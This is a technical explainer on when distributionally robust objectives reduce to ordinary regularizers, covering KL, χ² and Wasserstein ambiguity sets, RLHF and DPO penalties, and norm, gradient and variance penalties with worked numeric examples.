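# When robust alignment objectives reduce to ordinary regularizers

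## What it means for a robust objective to reduce to a regularizer

In machine learning, a regularizer is a penalty added to the main training objective to discourage extreme solutions. A robust objective scores a model by its worst result over a specified set of alternatives, such as shifted data or mistaken rewards, and training looks for the model whose worst result is best. One can often solve for that worst case analytically, and the robust objective then equals the ordinary one plus a familiar penalty, such as a norm, a variance, an entropy or a KL divergence. Developers routinely use penalties of this kind when they train language models on human preferences, so the equivalence can help explain what their training protects against.

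### Ordinary and robust objectives

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, $z$ for a data point and $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the loss on that point. The true distribution of the data is unknown. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe the usual substitute, the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which puts equal weight on each training example. This is the nominal distribution. The ordinary objective minimizes the average loss under it:

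$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \hat P}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, which contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the nominal one:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta,z)],\qquad \mathcal U=\{P: D(P,\hat P)\le\rho\}.$$

When the radius $\rho$ is zero, the set contains only $\hat P$, and the robust objective equals the ordinary one. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a decision-maker, who picks $\theta$, and a fictitious adversary, who picks $P$. With rewards instead of losses, the decision-maker maximizes and the adversary minimizes, which gives a max-min problem.

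A regularized problem minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta,z)]+w\,\Omega(\theta)$ without an adversary, where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $w$ its weight. A reduction is a proof that the inner maximum in the robust problem equals or approximately equals this sum. The radius of the ambiguity set determines the weight, and the set's shape determines the form of the penalty.

### Three ways to measure the radius

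Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the distances in common use, and three of them matter here. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\!\left[\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right].$$

The χ² divergence is the mean squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, taken under the second:

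$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The KL and χ² divergences of $P$ from $Q$ are both infinite if $P$ gives weight to an outcome that $Q$ rules out. An adversary that must stay within a fixed KL or χ² divergence of the empirical distribution can therefore reweight the training examples but cannot add new ones. Chen and Paschalidis point out that this restriction could hurt performance on new data.

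The Wasserstein distance lets the data points move. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance is the least average cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where cost depends on how far each grain travels:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

and $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans, that is, joint distributions whose two marginals are $P$ and $Q$.

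Suppose coin $Q$ is fair and coin $P$ lands heads 60% of the time. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is about 0.020 and the χ² divergence is 0.04, whatever numbers we assign to heads and tails. The Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ does depend on those numbers. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, a tenth of the probability mass moves a distance of 1, so $W_1=0.1$. If heads is 10 instead, the same mass moves a distance of 10, so $W_1=1$.

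### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices, usually on the assumption that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi$, which is the language model viewed as a distribution over responses, to maximize

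$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to it. The learned reward is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what people want. It is least trustworthy on responses unlike those that people compared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The penalized objective above has a known solution, $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. One can therefore write the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO fits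 the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response that the person chose and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected.

### Two responses and an adversary

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with learned rewards $\hat r=(1.0,\,0.8)$. A policy is a pair of probabilities $\pi=(p,\,1-p)$. The ordinary objective is the expected reward $\pi\cdot\hat r$, and the best policy always gives the first response.

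Now let an adversary add any vector $\delta$ to the rewards, provided its Euclidean length is at most 0.5. The adversary wants $\pi\cdot\delta$ as low as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this product cannot fall below $-0.5\,\|\pi\|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points directly against the policy, at $\delta=-0.5\,\pi/\|\pi\|$. So the robust value is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le 0.5}\pi\cdot(\hat r+\delta)=\pi\cdot\hat r-0.5\,\|\pi\|.$$

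A norm penalty replaces the adversary. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves the same rule for decisions made over many steps: if the reward vector in each state may lie anywhere in a ball of radius $\alpha$, the robust problem is the ordinary problem with $\alpha\|\pi\|$ subtracted in that state.

| Policy | Expected reward | $\|\pi\|$ | Worst-case rewards | Robust value |
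|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1.000 | 1.000 | (0.500, 0.800) | 0.500 |
| Even split | 0.900 | 0.707 | (0.646, 0.446) | 0.546 |
| About 65/35 | 0.929 | 0.737 | (0.561, 0.561) | 0.561 |

If a policy always gives the first response, the adversary can use its whole budget to lower that response's reward. Splitting the probability between the two responses forces the adversary to split its budget too, which does less damage because two cuts of 0.354 have the same Euclidean length as one cut of 0.5. An even split, however, hedges too much and gives up expected reward. Setting the derivative of the robust value to zero gives the optimum, $p\approx0.647$, where the two responses have equal worst-case rewards and the policy gains nothing by shifting probability toward either one.

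The shape of the ambiguity set matters at least as much as its size. If the adversary could lower each reward independently by up to 0.5, every policy's expected reward would fall by exactly 0.5, because the probabilities sum to 1. With a constant penalty, the robust policy would be the ordinary one, which always gives the first response.

### Four things called "equivalence"

In the two-response example, the robust and penalized objectives give the same score to every policy, not only to the best one. This is the strongest sense in which people use "equivalence", and whether it holds can depend on the data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove it for a linear classifier $w$ with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by a safe margin and grows linearly as they fall short of that margin.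 An adversary who may shift the training points by a total distance of $c$ adds exactly $c\|w\|$ to the loss, provided that no linear boundary separates the two classes. Under that condition, at least one example is always misclassified, and the adversary can move it the full distance $c$ in a direction that raises its loss at every step.

A weaker claim is that two objectives have the same solutions once their weights are adjusted. The standard support vector machine penalizes $\|w\|^2$ rather than $\|w\|$. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions agree up to a change of the trade-off parameter, because both the loss and the norm are convex. Their scores still differ, though, and the right adjustment depends on the data. A match on a single problem also may not carry over to others. In the two-response example, a KL penalty toward an even split, with $\beta\approx0.33$, produces the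 same 65/35 policy as the norm penalty. If the rewards change to $(1.0,\,0.6)$, the KL penalty gives about 77/23 and the norm penalty about 84/16.

Many results show only that the robust and regularized objectives agree to first order when the radius is small. For bounded losses and a broad class of divergences, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case expected loss equals the nominal expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with an error that shrinks faster than the square root of the radius. For a KL ball of radius $\rho$, the multiple is $\sqrt{2\rho}$. If the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the formula without the error term gives 0.600 at $\rho=0.02$, where the exact worst case is 0.5997, and 1.0 at $\rho=0.5$, where the exact worst case is about 0.95.

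The weakest of the four is a one-sided bound, where the penalized objective is never lower than the robust one but may be higher. With a χ² ball, the nominal loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations always bounds the worst case from above. For the same 0-or-1 loss, this bound is exact up to $\rho=1$, but at $\rho=4$ it equals 1.5, which is more than the maximum possible loss. For the classifier of Xu and colleagues, the relation also weakens to a one-sided bound when the classes are separable, as they always are under some popular feature maps such as the Gaussian kernel. A one-sided bound still prevents underestimating the worst-case loss, but minimizing it may not produce the model that minimizes the robust objective.

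### A radius is not a price

So far the adversary has had a budget, and every move within it was free. One can instead let the adversary go anywhere and charge for the distance. In the two-response example, with a price $\lambda$ per unit of squared length, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\pi\cdot(\hat r+\delta)+\lambda\|\delta\|^2=\pi\cdot\hat r-\frac{\|\pi\|^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The radius gave a norm and the price gives a squared norm. The two are related through

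$$\alpha\|\pi\|=\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\alpha^2+\frac{\|\pi\|^2}{4\lambda}\right\},$$

where the minimum falls at $\lambda=\|\pi\|/(2\alpha)$. The price that reproduces a given radius therefore depends on the policy. With $\alpha=0.5$ it happens to equal $\|\pi\|$, so the right price is 1.000 for the policy that always gives the first response, 0.707 for the even split and 0.737 for the best policy.

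If a designer fixes the adversary's penalty coefficient at 0.737, the best policy is again 65/35, but the match holds only for these rewards. With rewards $(1.0,\,0.6)$, the fixed coefficient leads to a policy of about 79/21, while the radius of 0.5 leads to 84/16. The designer would have to raise the coefficient to 0.857 to get 84/16. A fixed coefficient also implies a radius that changes as training changes the policy. At 0.737, the adversary moves the rewards by 0.48 against the even split and by 0.68 against the policy that always gives the first response.

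The same thing happens with data. Shafiee and colleagues state the general duality for transport distances, in which the worst case within a given radius equals a minimum over penalty weights, and the minimizing weight can change with the model. For the χ² bound, Kuhn and colleagues give this weight in closed form as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/(4\rho)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the model's loss under the nominal distribution. Anyone who fixes the penalty weight in advance, as is usual with $\beta$ in RLHF, learns the corresponding radius only afterwards.

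Priced adversaries are also very easy to come by. The convex conjugate of a penalty $\Omega$ is the function $\Omega^*(u)=\max_\pi\{\pi\cdot u-\Omega(\pi)\}$, and for any well-behaved convex penalty a second conjugation returns the original:

$$\Omega(\pi)=\max_u\,\{\pi\cdot u-\Omega^*(u)\}.$$

Subtracting $\Omega(\pi)$ from the expected reward is thus equivalent to letting an adversary lower the rewards by $u$, choosing $u$ to minimize the resulting expected reward plus $\Omega^*(u)$. For the squared norm, $\Omega^*$ is the quadratic term above. For the plain norm, it is zero inside a ball and infinite outside, so the adversary is again limited to a fixed radius. So the fact that a penalty has a robust interpretation is weak evidence that it protects against anything in particular.

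### Early results, and the question they raise

The correspondence between robustness and regularization predates its use in alignment. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimized the worst-case error of a least-squares fit whose inputs are unknown but bounded. They interpreted the method as a form of Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes the size of the solution. A decade later, Xu and colleagues extended the idea to support vector machines and proposed that robustness explains why regularized classifiers do well on new data. The standard explanation was that regularization limits the complexity of the model.

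Renaming a penalty cannot make the trained model any safer, because identical objectives have identical gradients and solutions. Both papers still claimed that the robust description was worth having for its own sake. El Ghaoui and Lebret named two practical gains, an exact bound on the robustness of the solution and a rigorous way to compute the penalty's weight. Xu and colleagues added that a norm penalty amounts to assuming the noise is equally large in every direction, so someone who knows otherwise can derive a better penalty from what they know about the noise.

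All of these gains depend on the ambiguity set being a believable account of what might go wrong. That is less obvious for the entropy and KL penalties, which Derman and colleagues recover from uncertain rewards only by using reward sets that change with the policy under evaluation. The Euclidean ball in the two-response example is fixed in advance, and 0.561 is a certificate, a proved bound that holds whenever the truth lies in the ambiguity set. If the true rewards are within 0.5 of $(1.0,\,0.8)$, the 65/35 policy earns at least 0.561. The bound does not cover rewards of $(0.3,\,0.8)$, which are 0.7 away, and there the policy earns about 0.476.

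## Moving the data points: Wasserstein robustness and norm or gradient penalties

An adversary with a Wasserstein budget changes the training examples, such as by slightly raising a blood-pressure reading or darkening a pixel. For linear models, the resulting increase in loss often reduces to a penalty equal to a norm of the model's weights. For other smooth models, it is approximately a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data.

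### A linear model with absolute loss

A model predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ as $w\cdot x$, with loss $|y-w\cdot x|$. The adversary may move the inputs by an average distance of at most $\rho$, but may not change the labels. The distributions it can reach form a Wasserstein ball with $p=1$.

Moving one example from $x$ to $x'$ changes the prediction by $w\cdot(x'-x)$. The most that the prediction can change per unit of distance is the dual norm of the weights,

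$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1} w\cdot u.$$

The error on that example therefore grows by at most $\|w\|_*\|x'-x\|$. The mean distance over the whole transport plan is at most $\rho$, so the average error grows by at most $\rho\|w\|_*$.

The adversary can reach this limit. It moves every example a distance $\rho$ in the direction that changes the prediction fastest, upward if the prediction is already too high and downward if it is too low. Every error then grows by exactly $\rho\|w\|_*$, so

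$$\max_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P|y-w\cdot x|=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}|y-w\cdot x|+\rho\|w\|_*.$$

Suppose the weights are $(3,4)$, the radius is 0.1, and an example has inputs $(1,1)$ and label 6. The model predicts 7, an error of 1. If distance is Euclidean, the adversary's best move is to $(1.06,\,1.08)$, which raises the prediction to 7.5 and gives a penalty of 0.5. If distance is the largest change in any single input (the maximum norm), its best move is to $(1.1,\,1.1)$, which raises the prediction to 7.7 and gives a penalty of 0.7.

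Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, derive the same formula from the dual problem, in which the adversary maximizes the increase in loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance it moves the data. If $\lambda$ is below $\|w\|_*$, the adversary can make this difference arbitrarily large by moving points far enough. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, the adversary can do no better than leave the data in place, so the maximum is zero. The dual problem chooses $\lambda$ to minimize $\lambda\rho$ plus this maximum, which gives $\rho\|w\|_*$. The argument also covers the hinge and logistic losses used in classification, with the penalty multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss.

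Fixing the radius and fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ therefore differ even more here than in the two-response example. With $\lambda$ fixed, the robust objective is the ordinary objective under the hard constraint $\|w\|_*\le\lambda$, with no penalty term.

In regression, the adversary can also be allowed to move the labels. Gao and colleagues show that if the transport cost is the size of the input change plus the size of the label change, the penalty becomes $\rho\max(\|w\|_*,1)$, because the adversary makes only whichever kind of change raises the loss more. For weights $(3,4)$ the norm is above 1, so the penalty is the same as when only the inputs can move. For weights $(0.3,\,0.4)$ the norm is below 1, so the adversary moves the labels instead, and the penalty stays at 0.1 however much further the weights shrink.

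### Why the choice of distance matters

The dual norm depends on how the adversary pays for moves. With weights $(3,4)$ and radius 0.1, three common choices give:

| Cost of a move | Worst move | Dual norm of the weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.06, 0.08) | Euclidean length, 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any input | (0.1, 0.1) | Sum of absolute weights, 7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes | (0, 0.1) | Largest absolute weight, 4 | 0.4 |

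Like ridge regression, which penalizes $\|w\|^2$, the Euclidean penalty shrinks all the weights but usually sets none to zero. Its slope in the weight $w_i$ is $\rho w_i/\|w\|$, which approaches zero as $w_i$ does if other weights stay nonzero. Even a slightly useful input therefore keeps a small weight.

The maximum norm leads to the penalty of the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of absolute weights. The adversary can shift every input by 0.1 at the same time, so each weight adds $\rho|w_i|$ regardless of the others. The slope of this penalty is $\rho$ even for a tiny weight, so an input that cannot reduce the average error by at least $\rho$ per unit of weight gets a weight of exactly zero.

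So choosing between a ridge-like (Euclidean) penalty and a lasso-like one means making an assumption about errors in the data. The lasso penalty suits errors that can reach full size in every input at once, while the Euclidean penalty suits errors whose combined size is limited, so that a large error in one input leaves less room for error in the others.

### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

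With $p=1$, the worst-case squared loss is infinite. The adversary can move a fraction $1/m$ of the data by a distance $m\rho$. The average distance moved is still $\rho$, but the average loss rises by roughly $m\rho^2\|w\|_*^2$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. A ball with $p=2$ prevents this because it limits the mean squared distance.

Let $r_i$ be the error on example $i$ and $d_i$ the distance that the adversary moves it. The new error is at most $|r_i|+\|w\|_*d_i$. Root mean squares obey the triangle inequality, so the new root mean squared error (RMSE) is at most the old one plus $\rho\|w\|_*$. The two sides are equal when the adversary moves each example in proportion to its existing error. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the resulting formula as part of a more general theorem:

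$$\max_{W_2(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[(y-w\cdot x)^2]=\big(\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 2, and again let $\|w\|_*=5$ and $\rho=0.1$. The mean squared error is 2.5 and the RMSE is 1.581, so the worst-case mean squared error is $(1.581+0.5)^2=4.331$. The adversary reaches this value by moving the first example 0.063 and the second 0.126. Moving both by 0.1 would also use the full radius $\rho$, but would raise the mean squared error to only 4.25. Ridge regression with weight $\rho^2$ gives 2.75, far below the worst case, because it omits the cross term $2\rho\|w\|_*\mathrm{RMSE}$.

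Squaring a nonnegative quantity does not change where its minimum lies, so training against this adversary is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\|w\|_*$. When the maximum norm measures how far the adversary moves each data point, the objective becomes $\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\sum_i|w_i|$, known as the square-root lasso.

Taking the square root makes the penalty weight easier to choose. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) cites several results in which the best weight for the ordinary lasso depends on how noisy the labels are, while the best weight after taking the root does not. A penalty has to outweigh the random part of the loss's gradient, which for mean squared error grows in proportion to the noise. Taking the root divides the gradient by the RMSE, which also grows in proportion to the noise, so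 the noise level cancels. In the robust formula, $\rho$ doesn't depend on the scale of the label noise either, because it is a distance between inputs.

A different adversary leads to nearly the same objective. Chen and Paschalidis recount a result of Xu and colleagues on linear regression in which the adversary disturbs one input at a time across the whole dataset. The values of input $i$ form a column of $n$ numbers, and the adversary may add to it any vector of length up to $c_i$. The worst-case residual length is

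$$\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_i c_i|w_i|,$$

reached when every disturbance lines up with the existing residuals. Setting each $c_i$ to $\rho\sqrt n$ gives $\sqrt n$ times the square-root lasso. Nothing requires the $c_i$ to be equal, though. A laboratory test with unreliable readings could have a larger $c_i$ than a patient's age, and its weight would then cost more.

### Most losses depend on the order of the distance

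For absolute loss, the penalty is $\rho\|w\|_*$ for every $p\ge1$, because the adversary's best plan moves every example by exactly $\rho$, which all of the balls allow. Wu and colleagues prove that for $p>1$, linear functions and scaled or shifted absolute values are the only convex losses for which the robust objective reduces to the average loss plus a fixed multiple of $\rho\|w\|_*$ for every nominal distribution and radius.

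The hinge loss, for example, fails. It is $\max(1-\text{margin},\,0)$, where the margin of an example is $y\,(w\cdot x)$ with $y=\pm1$. Suppose that $\|w\|_*=5$ and $\rho=0.1$ as before, and that the only training example has a margin of 2, so its loss is zero.

With $p=\infty$, the adversary can move the example by at most 0.1, so the margin falls to 1.5 and the loss stays at zero. With $p=2$, its best option is to move 6.25% of the example's probability mass a distance of 0.4, which reduces the margin of that part to 0 and raises the average loss to 0.0625. With $p=1$, it can move a tenth of the mass a distance of 1 for an average loss of 0.40, or a hundredth of the mass a distance of 10 for 0.49. The average loss can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, the value given by the norm formula, but no distribution attains it.

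Kuhn and colleagues describe this behavior in general. When the cost of a move grows only in proportion to distance and the data space is unbounded, the adversary's best plans may send a vanishing share of the data infinitely far away. Kuhn and colleagues also show that this cannot happen if the data space is bounded or the cost grows faster than distance. Xu and colleagues needed inseparable classes because their adversary moves whole training points. A Wasserstein adversary with $p=1$ can always move a small fraction of an example's weight over the boundary, so the hinge result here holds for separable classes too.

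A norm penalty on a classifier's weights is therefore a strange model of measurement noise. For examples the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, the exact result for $p=1$ gives protection against a few absurd inputs rather than small errors in many inputs.

The penalty takes other forms for other losses. With $p=\infty$ and a loss that only falls as the margin grows, Wu and colleagues show that the worst-case loss equals the average loss with every margin lowered by $\rho\|w\|_*$. For the exponential loss $e^{-t\,\text{margin}}$, used in the AdaBoost classification method, this multiplies the average loss by $e^{t\rho\|w\|_*}$ instead of adding a penalty to it. They also treat objectives that average only the worst outcomes. If the objective is the mean of the worst 5% of negative margins and $p=1$, the penalty is 20 times as large as for the plain mean, because the adversary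 can concentrate its whole budget on that 5%.

### Gradient penalties for smooth losses

A neural network has no single weight vector whose dual norm bounds the effect of a move. Near each training point, however, a smooth loss is almost linear in the data:

$$\ell(\theta,z+\Delta)\approx\ell(\theta,z)+\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z)\cdot\Delta.$$

The gradient here is with respect to the data point $z$, not the parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts. Its dual norm, $g_i=\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z_i)\|_*$, is the fastest rate at which the loss rises as the adversary moves example $i$. With $p=2$, the adversary has to divide a fixed mean squared distance among the examples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it does best to move each one in proportion to $g_i$, and it gains $\rho$ times the root mean square of the $g_i$. Gao and colleagues prove that

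$$\max_{W_2(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta,z)]+\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z_i)\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}+\text{error}.$$

This kind of penalty is called variation regularization or gradient regularization. When $p=\infty$, every example moves the same distance and the root mean square becomes a plain average.

The error is small compared with the radius. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, the proof bounds the error by $H\rho^2$. Generalization bounds commonly use a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset size $n$ grows, which leaves an error of order $1/n$. The penalty shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the error becomes smaller relative to the penalty with more data.

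The exact worst case is known for the squared-loss example. The gradient penalty is the cross term, $2\rho\|w\|_*\mathrm{RMSE}$, and its error is the remaining term, $\rho^2\|w\|_*^2$. Suppose that $\rho=1/\sqrt n$ and that the errors and weights stay as before.

| $n$ | Radius | Gradient penalty | Approximate worst case | Exact worst case | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.581 | 4.081 | 4.331 | 0.2500 |
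| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.158 | 2.658 | 2.661 | 0.0025 |

A hundred times as much data makes the penalty ten times smaller and the error a hundred times smaller.

Shafiee and colleagues add terms that turn the approximation into an upper bound at any radius. For $p=2$, under suitable growth limits on the loss and its derivatives, the extra term is $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the gradient's maximum rate of change. The bound is exact for squared loss, but it can be loose because it depends on the size of the curvature and ignores its sign. In their example, the loss is $-z^2/2$ and all the data lie at $z=0$, where the loss is at its maximum. The worst case is therefore 0, but their bound for $p=3$ is $\rho^2/2$.

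The bound is useful in training because finding the true worst case for a nonconvex loss is generally hard. When the largest rate of change of the gradient has a known formula, the bound consists of averages over the training data, so stochastic gradient descent can minimize it approximately. Researchers used gradient penalties as heuristics before this theory existed. Gao and colleagues connect the case $p=\infty$ to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors. They connect the case $p=2$ to methods for stabilizing generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

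### Conditions for an exact match

Shafiee and colleagues summarize earlier work that gives the simplest sufficient conditions. If $p=1$, the data can be any vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the loss is convex in the data, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. They also note that for $p>1$, the corresponding bound based on Lipschitz constants is not tight, even for convex losses.

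Chu and colleagues need neither convexity nor an unbounded space. For $p=1$, they ask for a number $L$ such that:

- no move from a training point to any possible data point changes the loss by more than $L$ times the cost of the move; and
- from each training point, some move that costs at least $\rho$ raises the loss at a rate of $L$, or as close to $L$ as one likes.

The worst case is then exactly the average loss plus $\rho L$. If the second kind of move has transport cost $d$, the adversary moves a share $\rho/d$ of that example's mass and leaves the rest. This has an average transport cost of $\rho$ and raises the loss by $\rho L$. The share is at most 1 because $d\ge\rho$.

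For $p>1$, the loss must be the $p$-th power of some nonnegative function $\psi$, just as squared error is the square of absolute error. The first condition applies to $\psi$ unchanged. The second must hold at one distance for each example, $\rho\,\psi(z_i)$ divided by the $p$-th root of the average loss. This is the same rule as in the squared-loss example, where points with larger errors move farther. (If the average loss is zero, any distance of at least $\rho$ will do.) The worst-case loss is then the $p$-th root of the average loss, plus $\rho L$, all raised to the power $p$.

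These conditions allow some odd adversaries. Let $z$ be the inputs and label of an example together, and let the transport cost from $z$ to $z'$ be $\|z'-z\|\,\|z'+z\|$ in Euclidean norms. Under this cost, Chu and colleagues recover ordinary ridge regression exactly. The change in squared error is a product of two factors, one linear in $z'-z$ and the other in $z'+z$, so $L=1+\|w\|^2$ and the penalty is $\rho(1+\|w\|^2)$. But this adversary can replace any example $z$ with $-z$ at zero transport cost, while the same small step has a higher transport cost if the example is large. It is hard to think of a source of error that works this way, which is a reason to doubt that ridge regression succeeds because of this kind of robustness.

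### Bounded inputs and large radii

Many inputs have a limited range. Pixels, for instance, cannot be brighter than white. In the earlier example, with weights $(3,4)$, inputs $(1,1)$ and label 6, the model predicts 7, which is already too high. If each input must lie between 0 and 1, the adversary cannot raise either one. Its best option is to move some of the mass to $(0,0)$, where the error is 6. This increases the error by 5 over a distance of 1.414, a rate of 3.54, which is lower than the weight norm of 5. At radius 0.1, the worst-case average error is 1.354, while the norm formula gives 1.5.

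In this case the formula of Chu and colleagues still holds, but with $L=3.54$ in place of the dual norm. $L$ now depends on where the example lies, so several examples may have no common rate. Chu and colleagues then bound the penalty between $\rho$ times the average of the individual rates and $\rho$ times the largest one, neither of which is simply a norm of the weights.

A loss that levels off causes a similar problem at large radii. Chu and colleagues study the hard sigmoid, which is 0 up to a point, rises in a straight line and then stays at 1. Let the loss be $(w\cdot z+1)/2$, clipped to stay between 0 and 1, with weights $(3,4)$, Euclidean costs and a single training point at the origin. The loss there is 0.5, and its slope in the steepest direction is 2.5. The norm formula correctly gives 0.75 at a radius of 0.1 and 1 at a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 0.5 it gives 1.75, which is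 too high because the loss never exceeds 1.

In that last case, the regularizing effect also disappears. At radius 0.5, any weights with a Euclidean norm of 2 or more have the same worst-case loss of 1. Shrinking the weights from a norm of 5 to a norm of 3 would reduce the norm penalty but not improve the robust objective.

### Changes to labels

The classification results above assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so the adversary cannot change labels. Gao and colleagues consider this reasonable for image datasets with correct labels. When labels are uncertain, they note, the equivalence fails, although the robust problem can still reduce to a convex program. In preference data the labels are human choices, so the assumption ignores errors from careless or inconsistent answers.

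Flipping a label has a different effect from moving a data point slightly. Chen and Paschalidis describe an adversary who may flip a fixed number of labels. Three examples with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1 have hinge losses of 0, 0.5 and 2, and flipping their labels would change the losses to 3, 1.5 and 0. An adversary with one flip chooses the first example, which the classifier got right most confidently, and adds 3 to the total loss. This increase depends on the margins of individual examples, so no penalty on the norm of the weights alone can reproduce it.

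### Text and other discrete data

Gao and colleagues take gradients over vectors of real numbers, but a text is a sequence of words and can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The conditions of Chu and colleagues allow a discrete space with any cost function, but $L$ then comes from comparing one text with another. Suppose a training text has a loss of 0.2, and the alternative that raises the loss most per unit of distance is at distance 2 with a loss of 1.0. With $p=1$ and radius 0.1, the adversary moves 5% of the mass to that alternative and raises the average loss by 0.04. Computing this increase requires a search over texts rather than a gradient.

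The usual way to avoid the search is to represent each text as a vector, called an embedding. A loss that depends on the embedding has a gradient with respect to it, so one can define a gradient penalty. The same difficulty arises in Wasserstein DPO, a robust variant of DPO, because its data are prompts and responses.

Almost none of the vectors near a training text correspond to any text. If the adversary may choose any vector, the worst-case loss is at least as high as it would be over real texts, so it is still a valid upper bound, though perhaps a very loose one. The gradient penalty alone does not guarantee an upper bound, because it measures the slope at the training text, and the next real text may be too far away for that slope to predict the loss there.

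The choice of embedding also determines which texts count as close. An embedding may place "Take this with food" and "do not take this with food" close together because they share most of their words. A small radius around one then includes the other, even though it reverses the advice and the correct response to it may be entirely different. The same radius could exclude a harmless paraphrase that uses different words.

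## Reweighting the data: variance penalties, exponential weights and the return of the ordinary classifier

An adversary limited by a χ² or KL divergence can only reweight the training examples, so there is no need to define a distance between texts. For a small χ² radius, the robust objective is the ordinary one plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. When the KL divergence is penalized rather than capped, each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. In classification, though, training against a reweighting adversary often produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

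### From a χ² radius to a variance penalty

Suppose a model has losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on $n$ training examples, with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}$. The adversary multiplies the loss on example $i$ by a weight $r_i$. The weights must be nonnegative and average 1, and the mean of $(r_i-1)^2$ may be at most $\rho$. Because the weights average 1,

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i (r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

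By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$. It reaches that value when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

$$r_i=1+\sqrt{\rho/\mathrm{Var}}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

The worst case is therefore $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$, as long as none of these weights is negative. Take four examples with losses 0, 1, 1 and 2, so that the mean is 1 and the variance 0.5:

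| Radius | Weights in the formula | Formula | True worst weights | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.25 |
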